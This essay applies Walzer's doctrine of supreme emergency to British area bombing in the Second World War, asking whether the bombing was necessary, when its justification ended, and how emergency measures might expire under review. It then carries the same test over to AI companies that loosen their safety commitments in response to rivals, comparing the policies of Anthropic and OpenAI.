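### The chance of success

In a paper of 3 September 1940, Churchill told his government that the fighters were Britain's salvation and that "the bombers alone" provided the means of victory. He was therefore relying on the fighters to avert defeat and on the bombers to win the war. Walzer's argument requires the bombers to make a radical difference to whether Nazi rule over Europe would ever end, not just to how soon.

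Some evidence from that autumn was encouraging. Agents and neutral travellers reported that the first raids had shaken the German public, and in late October the British representative in Belgrade wrote that morale in Berlin was falling daily. Webster and Frankland find little truth in such early reports, but the leaders didn't know this, and on an evidence-relative standard they could give the reports some weight.

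They also had strong reasons for doubt. Churchill had written in 1917 that bombing civilians was unlikely to make a nation surrender, because German raids on Britain had roused people's fighting spirit. In the autumn of 1940, two months of bombing killed about 14,000 civilians in London without bringing the government near surrender. The Chiefs of Staff drew on this experience in January 1941. They believed German morale was weaker than British morale and might collapse quickly, but they warned that the effects of raids on towns tended to be temporary and that the Nazi government would be prepared for them. They also judged Bomber Command too small to make morale its main target.

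The Butt Report weakened the case further. A few weeks later, Portal pressed for a force of 4,000 heavy bombers to break Germany. Churchill replied that it was very doubtful whether bombing by itself would be decisive. He thought people had greatly exaggerated its physical and moral effects, and that at most it would be a serious and growing annoyance to the enemy. In October 1941 he again cautioned Portal against unbounded confidence in bombing. He had still not recovered his earlier faith in it by 13 March 1942, a month after the area bombing directive, when he described the bomber as "not decisive" but "a formidable method of injuring the enemy".

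Churchill deserves some credit for changing his mind as the evidence changed, but his doubts weaken the defence of the policy his government then adopted. He no longer believed, as he had in 1940, that bombing would be decisive. Bombing can still contribute to a victory without deciding it, but a serious annoyance to the enemy is much less than the radical difference that Walzer asks us to suppose. Leaders who want to justify killing civilians by a smaller contribution have to say what it is and why nothing else would provide it.

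In his minute, Cherwell calculated how many Germans bombing would make homeless, and the scientists who disputed his calculation were arguing about the number of houses. He only assumed that homeless people would lose the will to fight, and that Germany would have to stop fighting if they did. His evidence about morale came from British towns, where he thought people minded losing their homes more than almost anything else, yet those people had gone on working and fighting. Germans who wanted peace would also have had to overcome a police state. Even if Cherwell had been exactly right about the houses, the chance of victory would have been much lower than his confident conclusion suggests.

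His timetable is also a problem, because he was forecasting what bombers not yet built would achieve by the middle of 1943. A measure that takes fifteen months to work can be worth starting during an emergency, but only if the country can survive in the meantime by other means. If it can, those other means are holding off the immediate threat, and leaders have more time to look for an alternative to killing civilians. Bellamy similarly argues that destroying cities may weaken an enemy's war effort in the long run but does little to stop the immediate threat from its army.

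The case that bombing would succeed was probably strongest in late 1940, when there was little evidence either way and no other prospect of defeating Germany. Even then, the head of Bomber Command was reporting that most of his aircraft failed to find their targets. By early 1942 the prospects looked somewhat better, because the force was growing and a new radio navigation aid called Gee was coming into service. But British leaders also knew much more by then about how badly the bombing had gone. They did not have good evidence at either date that attacking civilians would radically improve the chance of defeating Germany.

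### Whether the exception ever applied

Bellamy argues that the RAF had itself created the choice between bombing cities and accepting defeat. Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through most of the 1920s, said that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy army, while "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". For two decades the service had prepared for this kind of war and neglected others. Walzer's best reply is that a government has to act with the forces it has. Churchill could not have gone back to 1920 and built a different air force, and the Germans were no less dangerous because British officers had planned badly. This reply works well for the summer of 1940 but becomes weaker with each month after that, because the government was still deciding which aircraft to build and what to train their crews to do, and it kept choosing heavy bombers.

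Bellamy also objects that nobody can tell in advance whether breaking the rules will work, so the doctrine cannot guide leaders during an emergency. This standard is too strict, since every decision in war rests on a forecast. Walzer can reply that leaders should be judged by what they had reason to believe. But the British leaders' own forecasts were poor, which weakens his example.

In later work (2008), Bellamy asked whether the people who ordered the bombing believed they were in a supreme emergency. He found that they never openly admitted to targeting civilians, mainly because they thought the British and American publics would not support it. They maintained that the damage to cities was a by-product of attacks on industry. Bellamy concluded that even liberal societies facing destruction are reluctant to give up the rule against killing civilians.

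The finding is consistent with there having been an emergency. Walzer's criteria concern the danger itself, not what ministers told the public, and Churchill's minute of July 1940 shows that he privately thought Britain had only one way to win. But secrecy made it harder to meet the duties that Walzer attaches to the wager, because leaders who deny what they are doing never have to defend it to anyone who might know of an alternative. Secrecy also conflicts with Walzer's view that a government forced to bomb cities should acknowledge that it is killing the innocent.

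Primoratz rejects the idea of a wager. He thinks Walzer focuses so much on the enormity of the threat that he gives too little weight to the enormity of the response. In his view, however desperate leaders are, they may attack civilians only if they have very strong reasons to believe both that the attack will work and that nothing else will. He calls the bombing of Germany an "utterly indefensible and unmitigated atrocity".

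A defender of Walzer could reply that nobody ever has very strong reasons of this kind in a war that is going badly, so Primoratz has in effect restored the absolute ban he says he rejects. This objection has some merit. But Walzer's standard isn't much easier to meet, since he requires that there be no reasonable chance of another way. The British evidence meets neither standard, so one can reach Primoratz's verdict on the bombing without accepting his stricter rule.

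Nathanson raises a different difficulty, which Primoratz discusses. Britain itself was not facing enslavement or extermination in 1940, so it did not meet the narrower of Walzer's descriptions of an emergency. Walzer has a good answer, because he was thinking of all the peoples who would remain under Nazi rule if Britain gave up, and some of them faced extermination. Primoratz allows that a threat to several peoples is a stronger reason for extreme measures than a threat to one.

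Lammers (1983), in *Area Bombing in World War II*, judges Walzer's reconstruction of the British situation inadequate. Walzer can answer that he offered a supposition, not a history, and that his principle holds for any leader who really is in the position he describes. This does not answer Lammers's other objection, that even if Walzer had the facts right, he overlooks the difficulty facing a politician who starts an immoral practice to defeat an evil regime, since the practice may become an ordinary part of life afterwards.

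Walzer calls the British decision "the crucial precedent" for the firebombing of Tokyo and then for Hiroshima, and he admits that only the direct consequences of the crime a leader wagers are certain. No minister in 1940 could have foreseen Hiroshima, but it did not take much foresight to see that a government that built a large force for burning cities, and told its commanders that this was how to win, would find the force hard to stop. Walzer leaves that risk out of his wager, though it should count among the dangers that the measure adds.

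Most of these objections concern the British case, and Walzer's doctrine could hold even if the bombing did not meet its conditions. Lund argues that the doctrine fits Walzer's belief in several independent sources of moral value, including the survival of political communities. A reader can accept all of that and still conclude that the British had not shown the bombing to be necessary. Walzer would then have a rule for extreme cases without a clear historical example of its proper use.

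## Why Walzer held that the justification ended in 1942

Walzer holds that whatever justification Britain had for bombing German cities in 1940 ended in the summer of 1942, a date he takes from Churchill. In July of that year, Churchill recalled that when Britain was fighting alone, it had planned to win by shattering Germany from the air. Since then, he said, the enormous damage the Russians had done to the German army and the entry of the United States into the war had "rendered other possibilities open". Walzer calls this the decisive point and holds that from then on the British should have aimed only at legitimate military targets.

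Churchill drew the opposite conclusion. He had conceded that bombing cities was no longer the only way to win, but he said it would be a mistake to drop the original idea, because ruthless bombing on an ever-increasing scale would cripple the German war effort and make life intolerable for most Germans. He wanted more bombing because it was useful. Usefulness is enough to justify attacking a railway yard, but Walzer's exception permits bombing cities only when it is necessary.

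### What had changed

By 1942, a German victory seemed less close than it had in 1940, and Britain had other ways to prevent one. Nazi Germany was no less evil. It had begun the systematic murder of Europe's Jews in the meantime, so the danger was, if anything, more horrifying. Either change in Britain's situation could have happened without the other, and either alone would end the permission. Churchill's remark was about the alternatives. Bellamy, summarising Walzer, puts more weight on the closeness of a German victory, which receded as the new allies joined the war and Germany suffered its first setbacks.

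Bellamy objects that Britain was never really alone. It had considerable help from Australia, Canada, India and the rest of the Commonwealth, and partisans were fighting the Germans in occupied Europe. This correction is fair, but the contrast with 1942 mostly remains, because the Commonwealth could help Britain hold out, while the Soviet Union and the United States could defeat the German army.

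Walzer judges the later bombing more harshly than the decision of 1940, which he thinks was right even though it left leaders with dirty hands. He argues that once the emergency had passed, Churchill and Harris "faced no moral dilemma" and should simply have stopped. He sees a faint admission of this in how Britain treated Harris after the war. Harris did not receive a peerage, unlike other well-known commanders. Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the fighter pilots who died, but none for the bomber crews, who suffered far heavier losses.

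### How much of the killing came later

The permission covered the years in which Britain was least able to bomb cities. Schwarz (2006), in *Fire From the Sky*, notes that Britain lacked the aircraft for an intense campaign against cities while it was fighting alone, and acquired them only after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. Sanders and Grint (2017), in *The Interplay of the Dirty Hands of British area bombing*, report that more than 67,000 tons of bombs were dropped on Germany in March 1945, the peak of the campaign. This was nearly ten times the tonnage British crews had aimed at population centres in the whole war up to July 1941. They also report that the Allies dropped three-quarters of their total tonnage on Germany in the last eight months of the war. These later figures include bombs aimed at other targets, but they show that little of the destruction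 fell within Walzer's two years.

Walzer's casualty figures need correcting. He says British terror bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians, and seriously injured another 780,000. Sanders and Grint use the historian Richard Overy's more recent estimate of about 350,000 civilian deaths, while Schwarz gives 600,000.

The error is much larger for Dresden, which the Allies bombed in February 1945. Walzer writes that "something like 100,000 people" died there and refers readers to a 1963 book by David Irving, whose numbers historians have since rejected. A commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that the raids killed at most 25,000 people.

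The correction doesn't affect Walzer's verdict, since he objects to killing any number of innocent people for a quicker victory. But anyone using his figure to judge proportionality would overstate the deaths at least fourfold. The inflated figure also makes Dresden look exceptional, but ten days later Bomber Command attacked Pforzheim, a much smaller town, and killed 17,600 people, about a third of the population.

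### Whether anyone could have known in July 1942

Churchill spoke of other possibilities during a very bad summer for the Allies. The US Army Historical Series volume on the Eastern Front in 1942 describes severe Soviet defeats that spring and summer, as the Germans advanced to the Volga at Stalingrad and deep into the Caucasus. The Soviet armies stopped them only in October and surrounded the German Sixth Army in November. On 22 September, *Stalingrad* (1942), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, described a severe reaction in Britain and the United States as the city's defences crumbled. TIME's *After Stalingrad?* (1942) judged that the Germans were achieving their minimum aim for the year, to weaken Russia until it was no longer the main threat to their dominance.

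On an evidence-relative standard, then, a British minister in July 1942 could reasonably have feared that the Soviet Union would collapse and that a German victory would again be close. Walzer's date is early if it depends on how close defeat was, though it is easier to defend if it depends on whether there were alternatives. He asks only whether there was a reasonable chance of another way, and Churchill, who had as much information as anyone, had just said that there was. Even TIME, which was gloomy about the situation, assumed that the Red Army would fight on whether or not it held Stalingrad.

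Defenders of the bombing often ask for more than a reasonable chance of victory. Air & Space Forces Association's *Of Airpower and Morality* (2006) asks how Allied leaders, or anyone else, could have known at the time when Germany was beaten, since Stalin might have changed the course of the war by himself and Hitler had rockets and a nuclear programme. These points are true, but they show that victory was uncertain, not that the emergency continued. Nobody can be certain of winning a war until it is over, so if uncertainty were enough, every government at war could attack civilians until the enemy surrendered. The people who want to break the rule have to show that the emergency still exists, and they might have been able to do so again if the Soviet Union had collapsed that autumn.

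### Later end dates

The philosopher John Rawls accepts a similar exception. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) allows attacks on civilians only "in times of extreme crisis", and thinks Britain faced such a crisis while it stood alone against Germany's superior power. He extends the period until the Soviet Union had clearly beaten off the first German assault and could fight to the end. He suggests that this point might have come in the summer of 1942, and certainly came no later than the Battle of Stalingrad, which ended in February 1943.

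Rawls does not insist on the exact date. He holds, in words quoted by Neiman (2022), that "under no condition could Germany be allowed to win the war". His two reasons are the place of constitutional democracy in European culture and the peculiar evil of Nazism, which allowed no political relationship with its enemies and ruled them by terror. Rawls adds that whether the exception applies depends on a judgement about objective circumstances, not on balancing interests. The permission therefore does not continue just because bombing still brings some advantage.

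Sanders and Grint argue that the justification lasted much longer. They take Walzer to end it in 1941, a year earlier than he does in *Just and Unjust Wars*, but their argument also applies to his actual date. Following Overy, they say that battles such as Stalingrad look like turning points only in retrospect and that the outcome of the war remained uncertain well into 1943. The Normandy landings of June 1944 could have failed too. Until then, bombing was the only way for the Western Allies to attack Germany itself.

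They date the end of the justification to September 1944. By that summer the Allies had air superiority, their crews could hit precise targets in reasonable weather, and their armies were in France. Bomber Command had mainly supported the invasion since April, but when Harris regained control of it, he resumed firebombing cities.

| Writer | When the justification ended | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walzer | Summer 1942 | Britain had other ways to defeat Germany |
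| Rawls | Summer 1942, or Stalingrad at the latest | The Soviet Union had survived and could fight to the end |
| Sanders and Grint | September 1944 | The Allies had credible alternatives to area bombing |
| Harmon | About the end of 1944 | Allied power had far surpassed Germany's |

The two later dates rest on a weaker idea of necessity. Bombing may well have been the only way for Britain to strike Germany directly in 1943, but only preventing a Nazi victory might have justified killing civilians, and by then the Red Army was doing most of the fighting needed to prevent one. The disagreement matters most for raids such as the one on Hamburg in July 1943, which killed tens of thousands of people. It matters much less for the last months of the war, since none of these writers would defend the attack on Pforzheim, for example.

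### Harris's argument for a shorter war

Early in the war, Harris argued that bombers could stop Hitler by destroying cities but not by supporting armies. Later he argued that destroying cities would end the war sooner and so save more lives than it took. Walzer notes that this second argument is about how soon the war would be won and how many lives would be lost, and no longer about whether it would be won.

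Walzer's first reply is that even a utilitarian should count more than lives, including the quality of our lives, our civilisation and our shared abhorrence of murder. This is not very convincing when many lives are at stake. Someone who could save 100,000 people would need a better reason to refuse than the damage to public attitudes.

Walzer's main reply is that the victims had rights, and that acknowledging these rights rules out justifying their deaths by such calculations. This reply works well against the usual reasons for wanting a quick victory. Every army could save some of its soldiers by killing enough enemy civilians, so if saving soldiers justified killing civilians, civilians would have no protection in any war.

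But in this war, delay also gave the Germans time to murder more people. Harmon mentions the death camps among the reasons for continuing the bombing. This argument has the form that Walzer accepts for 1940, since the Nazis would do the killing if the Allies did not stop them. The extermination of whole peoples was already under way, and it would satisfy even Primoratz's narrow version of the exception. For Jews in occupied Europe, the date of victory decided whether they would live, so Walzer's contrast between victory and the speed of victory does not hold for them. Their emergency does not seem to have ended in 1942.

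City bombing would still have had to meet the conditions of necessity and prospect of success as a way of rescuing people in the camps. Harris would have needed evidence that it would shorten the war, and by more than other uses of the same aircraft would. Walzer reports that many experts think the Allies could have won earlier by concentrating on targets such as oil refineries. Suppose, with invented figures, that bombing cities ended the war two months earlier than no bombing at all, while bombing oil plants would have ended it three months earlier. The attacks on cities might have saved more people than they killed compared with doing nothing, but choosing them over attacks on oil would have killed a great many civilians and kept the camps running for another month.

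Between May and July 1944 the Germans and their Hungarian collaborators deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz. Jewish representatives made the more direct proposal that the Allies bomb the railways or the camp. Historians dispute how much this would have achieved, but its advocates at least aimed to stop the killing. Harris's case for area bombing did not depend on the camps, and neither he nor his superiors seem to have estimated how many of the prisoners it might save. The killing in the camps could have been a serious enough reason for an emergency measure, but it did not show that the measure required was burning German towns.

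### What the bombing achieved

Arguments about whether the bombing "worked" tend to conflate its effects on morale, production and the danger of defeat, although success in one does not establish success in another.

The bombing made Germans miserable but did not make them give up. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which Harmon cites, it destroyed or burnt one-fifth of German homes and made 7.5 million people homeless. The number made homeless over the whole war was about a third of what Cherwell had forecast for the middle of 1943, and Tizard's lower estimate was closer.

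The American survey found that bombed Germans lost faith in victory and in their leaders but generally kept working as long as they had the means. Sanders and Grint report that the post-war surveys judged the campaign a relative failure because it did not cause an internal collapse. The economist Maja Adena and her colleagues later compared bombing records with wartime treason trials and found more opposition to the regime in places that the Allies bombed more heavily. So the campaign weakened support for the Nazis, but not enough to end the war.

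Some German leaders were more worried at the time than the later surveys suggest they needed to be. After the attack on Hamburg, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that six more raids like it would bring arms production to a complete halt. The chief of staff of the German air force thought Stalingrad trifling by comparison. Schwarz argues that if well-informed Germans believed this, Bomber Command was not criminally irresponsible to believe it too. His argument is a reasonable defence of the forecast in the summer of 1943 but a poor defence of repeating it in 1945, when Hamburg's industry had long since recovered and Harris had devastated about 80 per cent of the urban areas on his list.

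German arms output rose during much of the bombing, but this does not prove that the campaign failed, as critics sometimes claim, because the right comparison is with what output would have been without the bombing. Sanders and Grint report that Overy thinks output would have grown further without the bombing, which put a "strict ceiling" on it. The economic historian Adam Tooze makes the stronger claim that the British attacks on the Ruhr in the spring and summer of 1943 disrupted steel and coal supplies so badly that the rapid growth in arms production stopped for the rest of the year. He also criticises Harris for turning to Berlin instead of keeping up the pressure on the Ruhr.

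The bombing also forced Germany to defend itself at home. The Air & Space Forces Association cites Speer's estimate that air defence tied up 10,000 guns, hundreds of thousands of troops and half the electronics industry. Harmon counts 850,000 able-bodied men and well over a million other people in air defence, repairs and firefighting. The German air force's heavy losses over Germany in 1943 and 1944 left it weaker on every other front.

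It is harder to say how much of this required attacks on civilians. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, whose book *Among the Dead Cities* Schwarz reviews, argues that defending against precision bombing alone would have taken as much of Germany's resources. Schwarz replies that the Germans had to guard every large town because any of them might be next, and that a shorter list of targets would have freed guns and men. He has a point about 1943. But factories, refineries, railway yards and bridges were also a long list of targets, and the threat of a raid ties down guns whether or not the raid is aimed at housing. Both post-war survey units found attacks on land transport among the most effective of the war. By late 1944 the German air force had largely gone, so wearing it down was no longer a reason for the bombing.

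Most of the measurable damage from the bombing came in 1943 or later, after the Soviet Union had survived. The damage helped the Allies win sooner, and perhaps with fewer losses in their own armies. Harris made this argument, but it does not show that Britain would have lost without attacking cities.

The best evidence for a larger effect concerns the alliance with Stalin. In August 1942, a month after his remark about other possibilities, Churchill went to Moscow and offered Stalin the bombing of German cities instead of the invasion of France that Stalin wanted. He told Stalin that Britain regarded German morale as a military target. According to Harmon, Stalin warmed to this and finally smiled. The promise may have made a separate Soviet peace with Germany less likely, but one good meeting is weak evidence of that. In any case, Sanders and Grint observe that this argument stopped applying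 in June 1944, when the Western Allies opened their front in France.

### The atomic bomb after November 1944

The American atomic programme also continued after its first justification, the fear that Germany would build a bomb first, had gone. Walzer says that moral anxiety rather than professional curiosity drove the scientists who proposed it. In a novel by the scientist C. P. Snow, most of a group of atomic scientists are prepared to use the bomb only if there is no other way to avoid losing the war against Hitler. Walzer says this was the more common view.

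The scientists' condition lapsed in November 1944, when news came that the German bomb project had failed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards for this reason, but almost nobody else did. For most of the others, the work was nearly finished, and it now had deadlines, budgets and a new possible use against Japan. The condition bound only the scientists, who, as Walzer points out, had no political power or following and so could not control the bomb once they had built it.

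Building the bomb differed from bombing cities because building a weapon does not kill anyone. The Americans could have finished the bomb and kept it unused, and a government might have had other reasons for wanting one. Discovering that Germany had failed to build a bomb therefore did not make further work wrong in the way that gaining new allies made Churchill's further attacks on civilians wrong. But the discovery removed many of the scientists' original reason for working on the bomb, and it should have led somebody to ask what the bomb was now for before the government decided where to drop it.

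### Expiry and review

British leaders knew their situation had changed, and Churchill described the change accurately in July 1942. But they had no arrangement for turning this knowledge into a decision. A government that claims an emergency permission should therefore write down at the outset the facts that would end it. For area bombing in the autumn of 1940, the list might have looked like this.

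| Fact that would end the permission | When it came about |
|---|---|
| A power able to defeat the German army joins the war and survives the first assault | Between December 1941 and February 1943 |
| The date by which advisers expect German morale to break passes without a collapse | Mid-1943, on Cherwell's forecast of 1942 |
| Crews can reliably hit military targets | Summer 1944 |

Any of these facts should have stopped the attacks on cities unless the government could make a new case for them. The second fact is easy to overlook. People who propose a harsh measure usually predict what it will achieve and by when, so checking the results on that date is a simple way to test whether the measure works.

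No list made in 1940 could have covered everything, so the government also needed fixed dates for review. Harmon writes that reason and morals require "not merely initial choices but occasional reassessment". The British had several natural occasions to reassess. One came in January 1943, when the Allies agreed at Casablanca on a new directive to replace the area bombing directive of February 1942. The new directive gave more prominence to military and industrial targets but kept German morale as an aim, and Harris went on destroying cities.

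A better opportunity came in April 1944, when preparations for Normandy largely interrupted the attacks on cities. Resuming them required a decision, and whoever made it could have asked for a fresh justification. Sanders and Grint think the Allied planners let Harris resume the attacks that September because their advance had stalled and they had temporarily run out of better ideas. In the last three months of 1944, the RAF dropped 65 per cent of its bombs on area and transport targets and 14 per cent on oil targets.

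Churchill called for a review only after Dresden. He drafted a memorandum saying it was time to reconsider bombing cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts". Portal objected that the purpose had always been to destroy industry and transport, and Churchill withdrew the draft. In the revised version, he argued mainly that the Allies would soon have to govern the country they were ruining, and he did not admit that the policy had been wrong. The memorandum helped to change the policy, but only weeks before the war ended.

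Biddle (2005), in *Sifting Dresden's Ashes*, asks whether wartime conditions allowed military leaders to look away as they violated their own principles. Regular reviews make that harder, provided the people running the measure don't conduct them. Harris had staked his reputation on area bombing and believed to the end that it was shortening the war. If he had controlled a review, he would have recommended more bombing. The measure should also lapse unless the reviewers renew it, so that the victims are protected if the reviewers delay or disagree.

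Rawls says a president or prime minister has to think these questions through well in advance, because near the end of a war people are too anxious, impatient and exhausted to listen. By 1945 Allied leaders had become used to bombing cities, and he thinks the attack on Hiroshima grew out of those earlier bombings.

An expiry rule carries risks. An enemy who learns of it may try to make it appear that the emergency is over, and a government may drop a measure just before it would have succeeded. These risks are tolerable if the government can renew the permission on good evidence. A more likely problem is that reviews will become a formality, with the same officials giving the same reasons every three months. Requiring them to compare each earlier forecast with what happened would at least make it embarrassing to treat the review as a formality.

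International human rights law uses a similar method for less extreme measures. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1966, lets a state suspend some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. It may do so only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", so a measure loses its legal basis once it is no longer strictly required. The state must tell the other parties which obligations it is suspending and why, and tell them again when the suspension ends. It may never suspend certain rights, including the right to life.

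## Whether dropping AI safety constraints is necessary to avoid losing a race

Governments that suspend rights under Article 4 must first proclaim an emergency. Nobody has proclaimed one over AI. But American officials, executives and researchers have argued since 2024 that their country must not lose an AI race. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, have written policies that allow them to loosen their own safety constraints in response to a rival's conduct. To meet the necessity condition, the companies would have to show that safer ways of dealing with the rival would not be enough.

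### Whether a test made for war applies

British bombers targeted the people living in German cities, but a company that skips a safety test isn't trying to harm anyone. A closer wartime parallel is a raid on a factory when families live nearby and could be hurt. Such a raid can be justified without a supreme emergency, but it still has to be necessary and proportionate. Just as Walzer wants soldiers to accept some danger to spare civilians, a company should accept some risk of falling behind to spare the people its systems might harm.

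Those people live in every country, and almost none of them has agreed to the risk. American voters have some say through Congress, but people in Kenya or Brazil have none, and a company has no authority to accept the risk for anyone. With so many people exposed, even a small probability means a large expected harm. If dropping a safeguard added a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive, the expected death toll would be about 800,000, which is more than Schwarz's figure for German civilian deaths in the whole bombing campaign.

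Sandin (2008), in *Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys*, asks whether the doctrine of supreme emergency covers dangers that no enemy intends, such as plagues and asteroids. He notes that its defenders usually have in mind measures against members of the group that poses the threat. In his test case, a deadly flu virus is emerging among poor farmers who know nothing about it, and the only way to save everyone else is to isolate them or force risky drugs on them. He concludes that Walzer's doctrine can be extended to such a case because a disease, like an army, can destroy a community. But he doubts that the doctrine is defensible, even when there is an enemy.

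An AI race involves both kinds of danger. A hostile state might use AI to dominate others, and an AI system might escape control without anybody intending it. But most of the people a reckless developer endangers are bystanders. They have even less to do with the threat than Sandin's farmers, who carry the virus, so harm to them counts at close to full weight.

Sandin also criticises Walzer's focus on communities. Suppose the only way to save our own small community would kill far more people, scattered so that no other community disappears. Walzer's reasoning seems to allow this, and Sandin finds that counterintuitive. A country that dropped safeguards to preserve its own way of life could be making a similar trade. Sandin holds that it would be morally unacceptable to expose the farmers to great risks "in order to reduce the risk to ourselves very slightly".

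Philosophers have applied just war theory to another measure that imposes risks on the whole world. In an interview for the Prindle Institute's *Climate Change is Unjust War* (2023), Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl argue that some states could be justified in geoengineering, deliberately altering the climate, without other countries' consent. They treat climate change as the moral equivalent of an aggressive war, so the state that acts is defending itself. A lack of consent therefore does not necessarily rule out such a measure. However, the argument is strongest for a state that others are harming, and a country leading an AI race is producing much of the danger itself.

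Schwenkenbecher (2009), in *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent*, adds two procedural requirements that are easy to apply to AI. The first is an appeal to the international community, which she counts as part of last resort because people who have not asked for help still have an option left. The second is a public declaration, which forces leaders to stop and reconsider. Sandin points out that announcing a measure can defeat it, since the farmers might run away. An announcement about AI safeguards might similarly encourage rivals to speed up, but it would also give the people at risk a chance to object or propose something better.

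### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for racing in June 2024. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set out and criticise this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Aschenbrenner argued that AI systems might take over AI research and improve themselves very quickly. A country slightly ahead could then reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, well before its rivals. That country might be able to find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship with such power could make its rule permanent, so he urged the United States to compete fiercely to stay ahead.

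He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country well ahead could use part of its lead to make its systems safe at the most dangerous moment, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. If it were only just ahead, it could not stop without risking that lead.

This is a much better argument than Baldwin's. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be a danger of the kind Walzer had in mind, and the rival would impose it. There is also a serious reason to postpone some safety work. More capable systems may help with it, and researchers can study a dangerous system more easily once something like it exists. A month of delay might therefore improve safety more later than it would now.

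Rendall and colleagues question several of its assumptions. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm it without intolerable harm. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The lead might not be decisive either, since the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent adversary, and others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

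Even if all of Aschenbrenner's assumptions are true, his argument supports having a lead but does not identify a safeguard that must be dropped. It also depends on somebody actually using the lead to improve safety. If a government keeps giving up safeguards to protect its lead, and never considers the lead large enough to use, it will have lost those safeguards without becoming any safer. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would treat a safety regime as an important goal.

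Official statements mostly stress the importance of winning. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. By September 2026 President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States led China and would continue to. A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In the passages Rendall and colleagues quote, neither the commission nor Trump nor Zuckerberg says which safeguard is an obstacle or how much delay it causes.

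The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race*, comes closer to a policy on safeguards. It promises to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". A government needs neither an emergency nor an argument about China to remove a rule that protects nobody. But if a rule does protect people, calling it unnecessary assumes what has to be shown. The plan also mentions other ways to compete, including stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, and calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. So one can accept most of it without accepting that competing requires dropping safety constraints.

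### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic changed its main safety promise because of what its competitors might do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new version without this commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the latter on its own.

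Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, treats pausing as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might be less safe as a result. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

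Supporters say the change was less dramatic than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments, but he would rather it admitted this openly than broke its word later.

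Whether Anthropic was honest about its promise is a separate question from whether it needed to drop it. The company fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones race past, but writes that this "has not yet arisen". It therefore removed the commitment in preparation for an emergency. A less risky option was to keep the promise and add an exception that would apply once there was good evidence that a reckless rival was about to overtake it. The exception would have kept Anthropic from being trapped by its own rule, and the rule would have stayed in force until then.

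The new policy does contain conditional commitments. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may end the delay earlier if it no longer thinks its lead is significant. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to improve safety. If there is strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong case that it has contained these risks, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

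Neither commitment covers the most likely kind of race, in which rivals are close behind and their safety measures are weak or unknown. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise to. Uncertainty about rivals therefore releases the company from its duty to delay, whereas the necessity condition puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to impose the risk.

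If Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument, meaning that its own systems add relatively little to the danger from everybody else's, its policy requires it to publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve. But the policy defines the argument in terms of risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. Each company can call the others' risks unavoidable, even though it is partly responsible for how fast the others are developing AI. The same problem arises in any emergency to which the decision-maker has contributed.

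The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* takes a narrower approach. If another developer releases or develops a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower them only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* summarizes the same conditions.

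The clause rests mainly on OpenAI's reasoning that a rival's reckless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can already download a rival's model and get instructions for a biological weapon, OpenAI's refusal of the same request may protect almost nobody. Relaxing the refusal would then add little danger and need no emergency to justify it. But this reasoning works only for safeguards against misuse. A rival's carelessness does not make it safer for OpenAI to stop monitoring its own models for signs that they are evading control.

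| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
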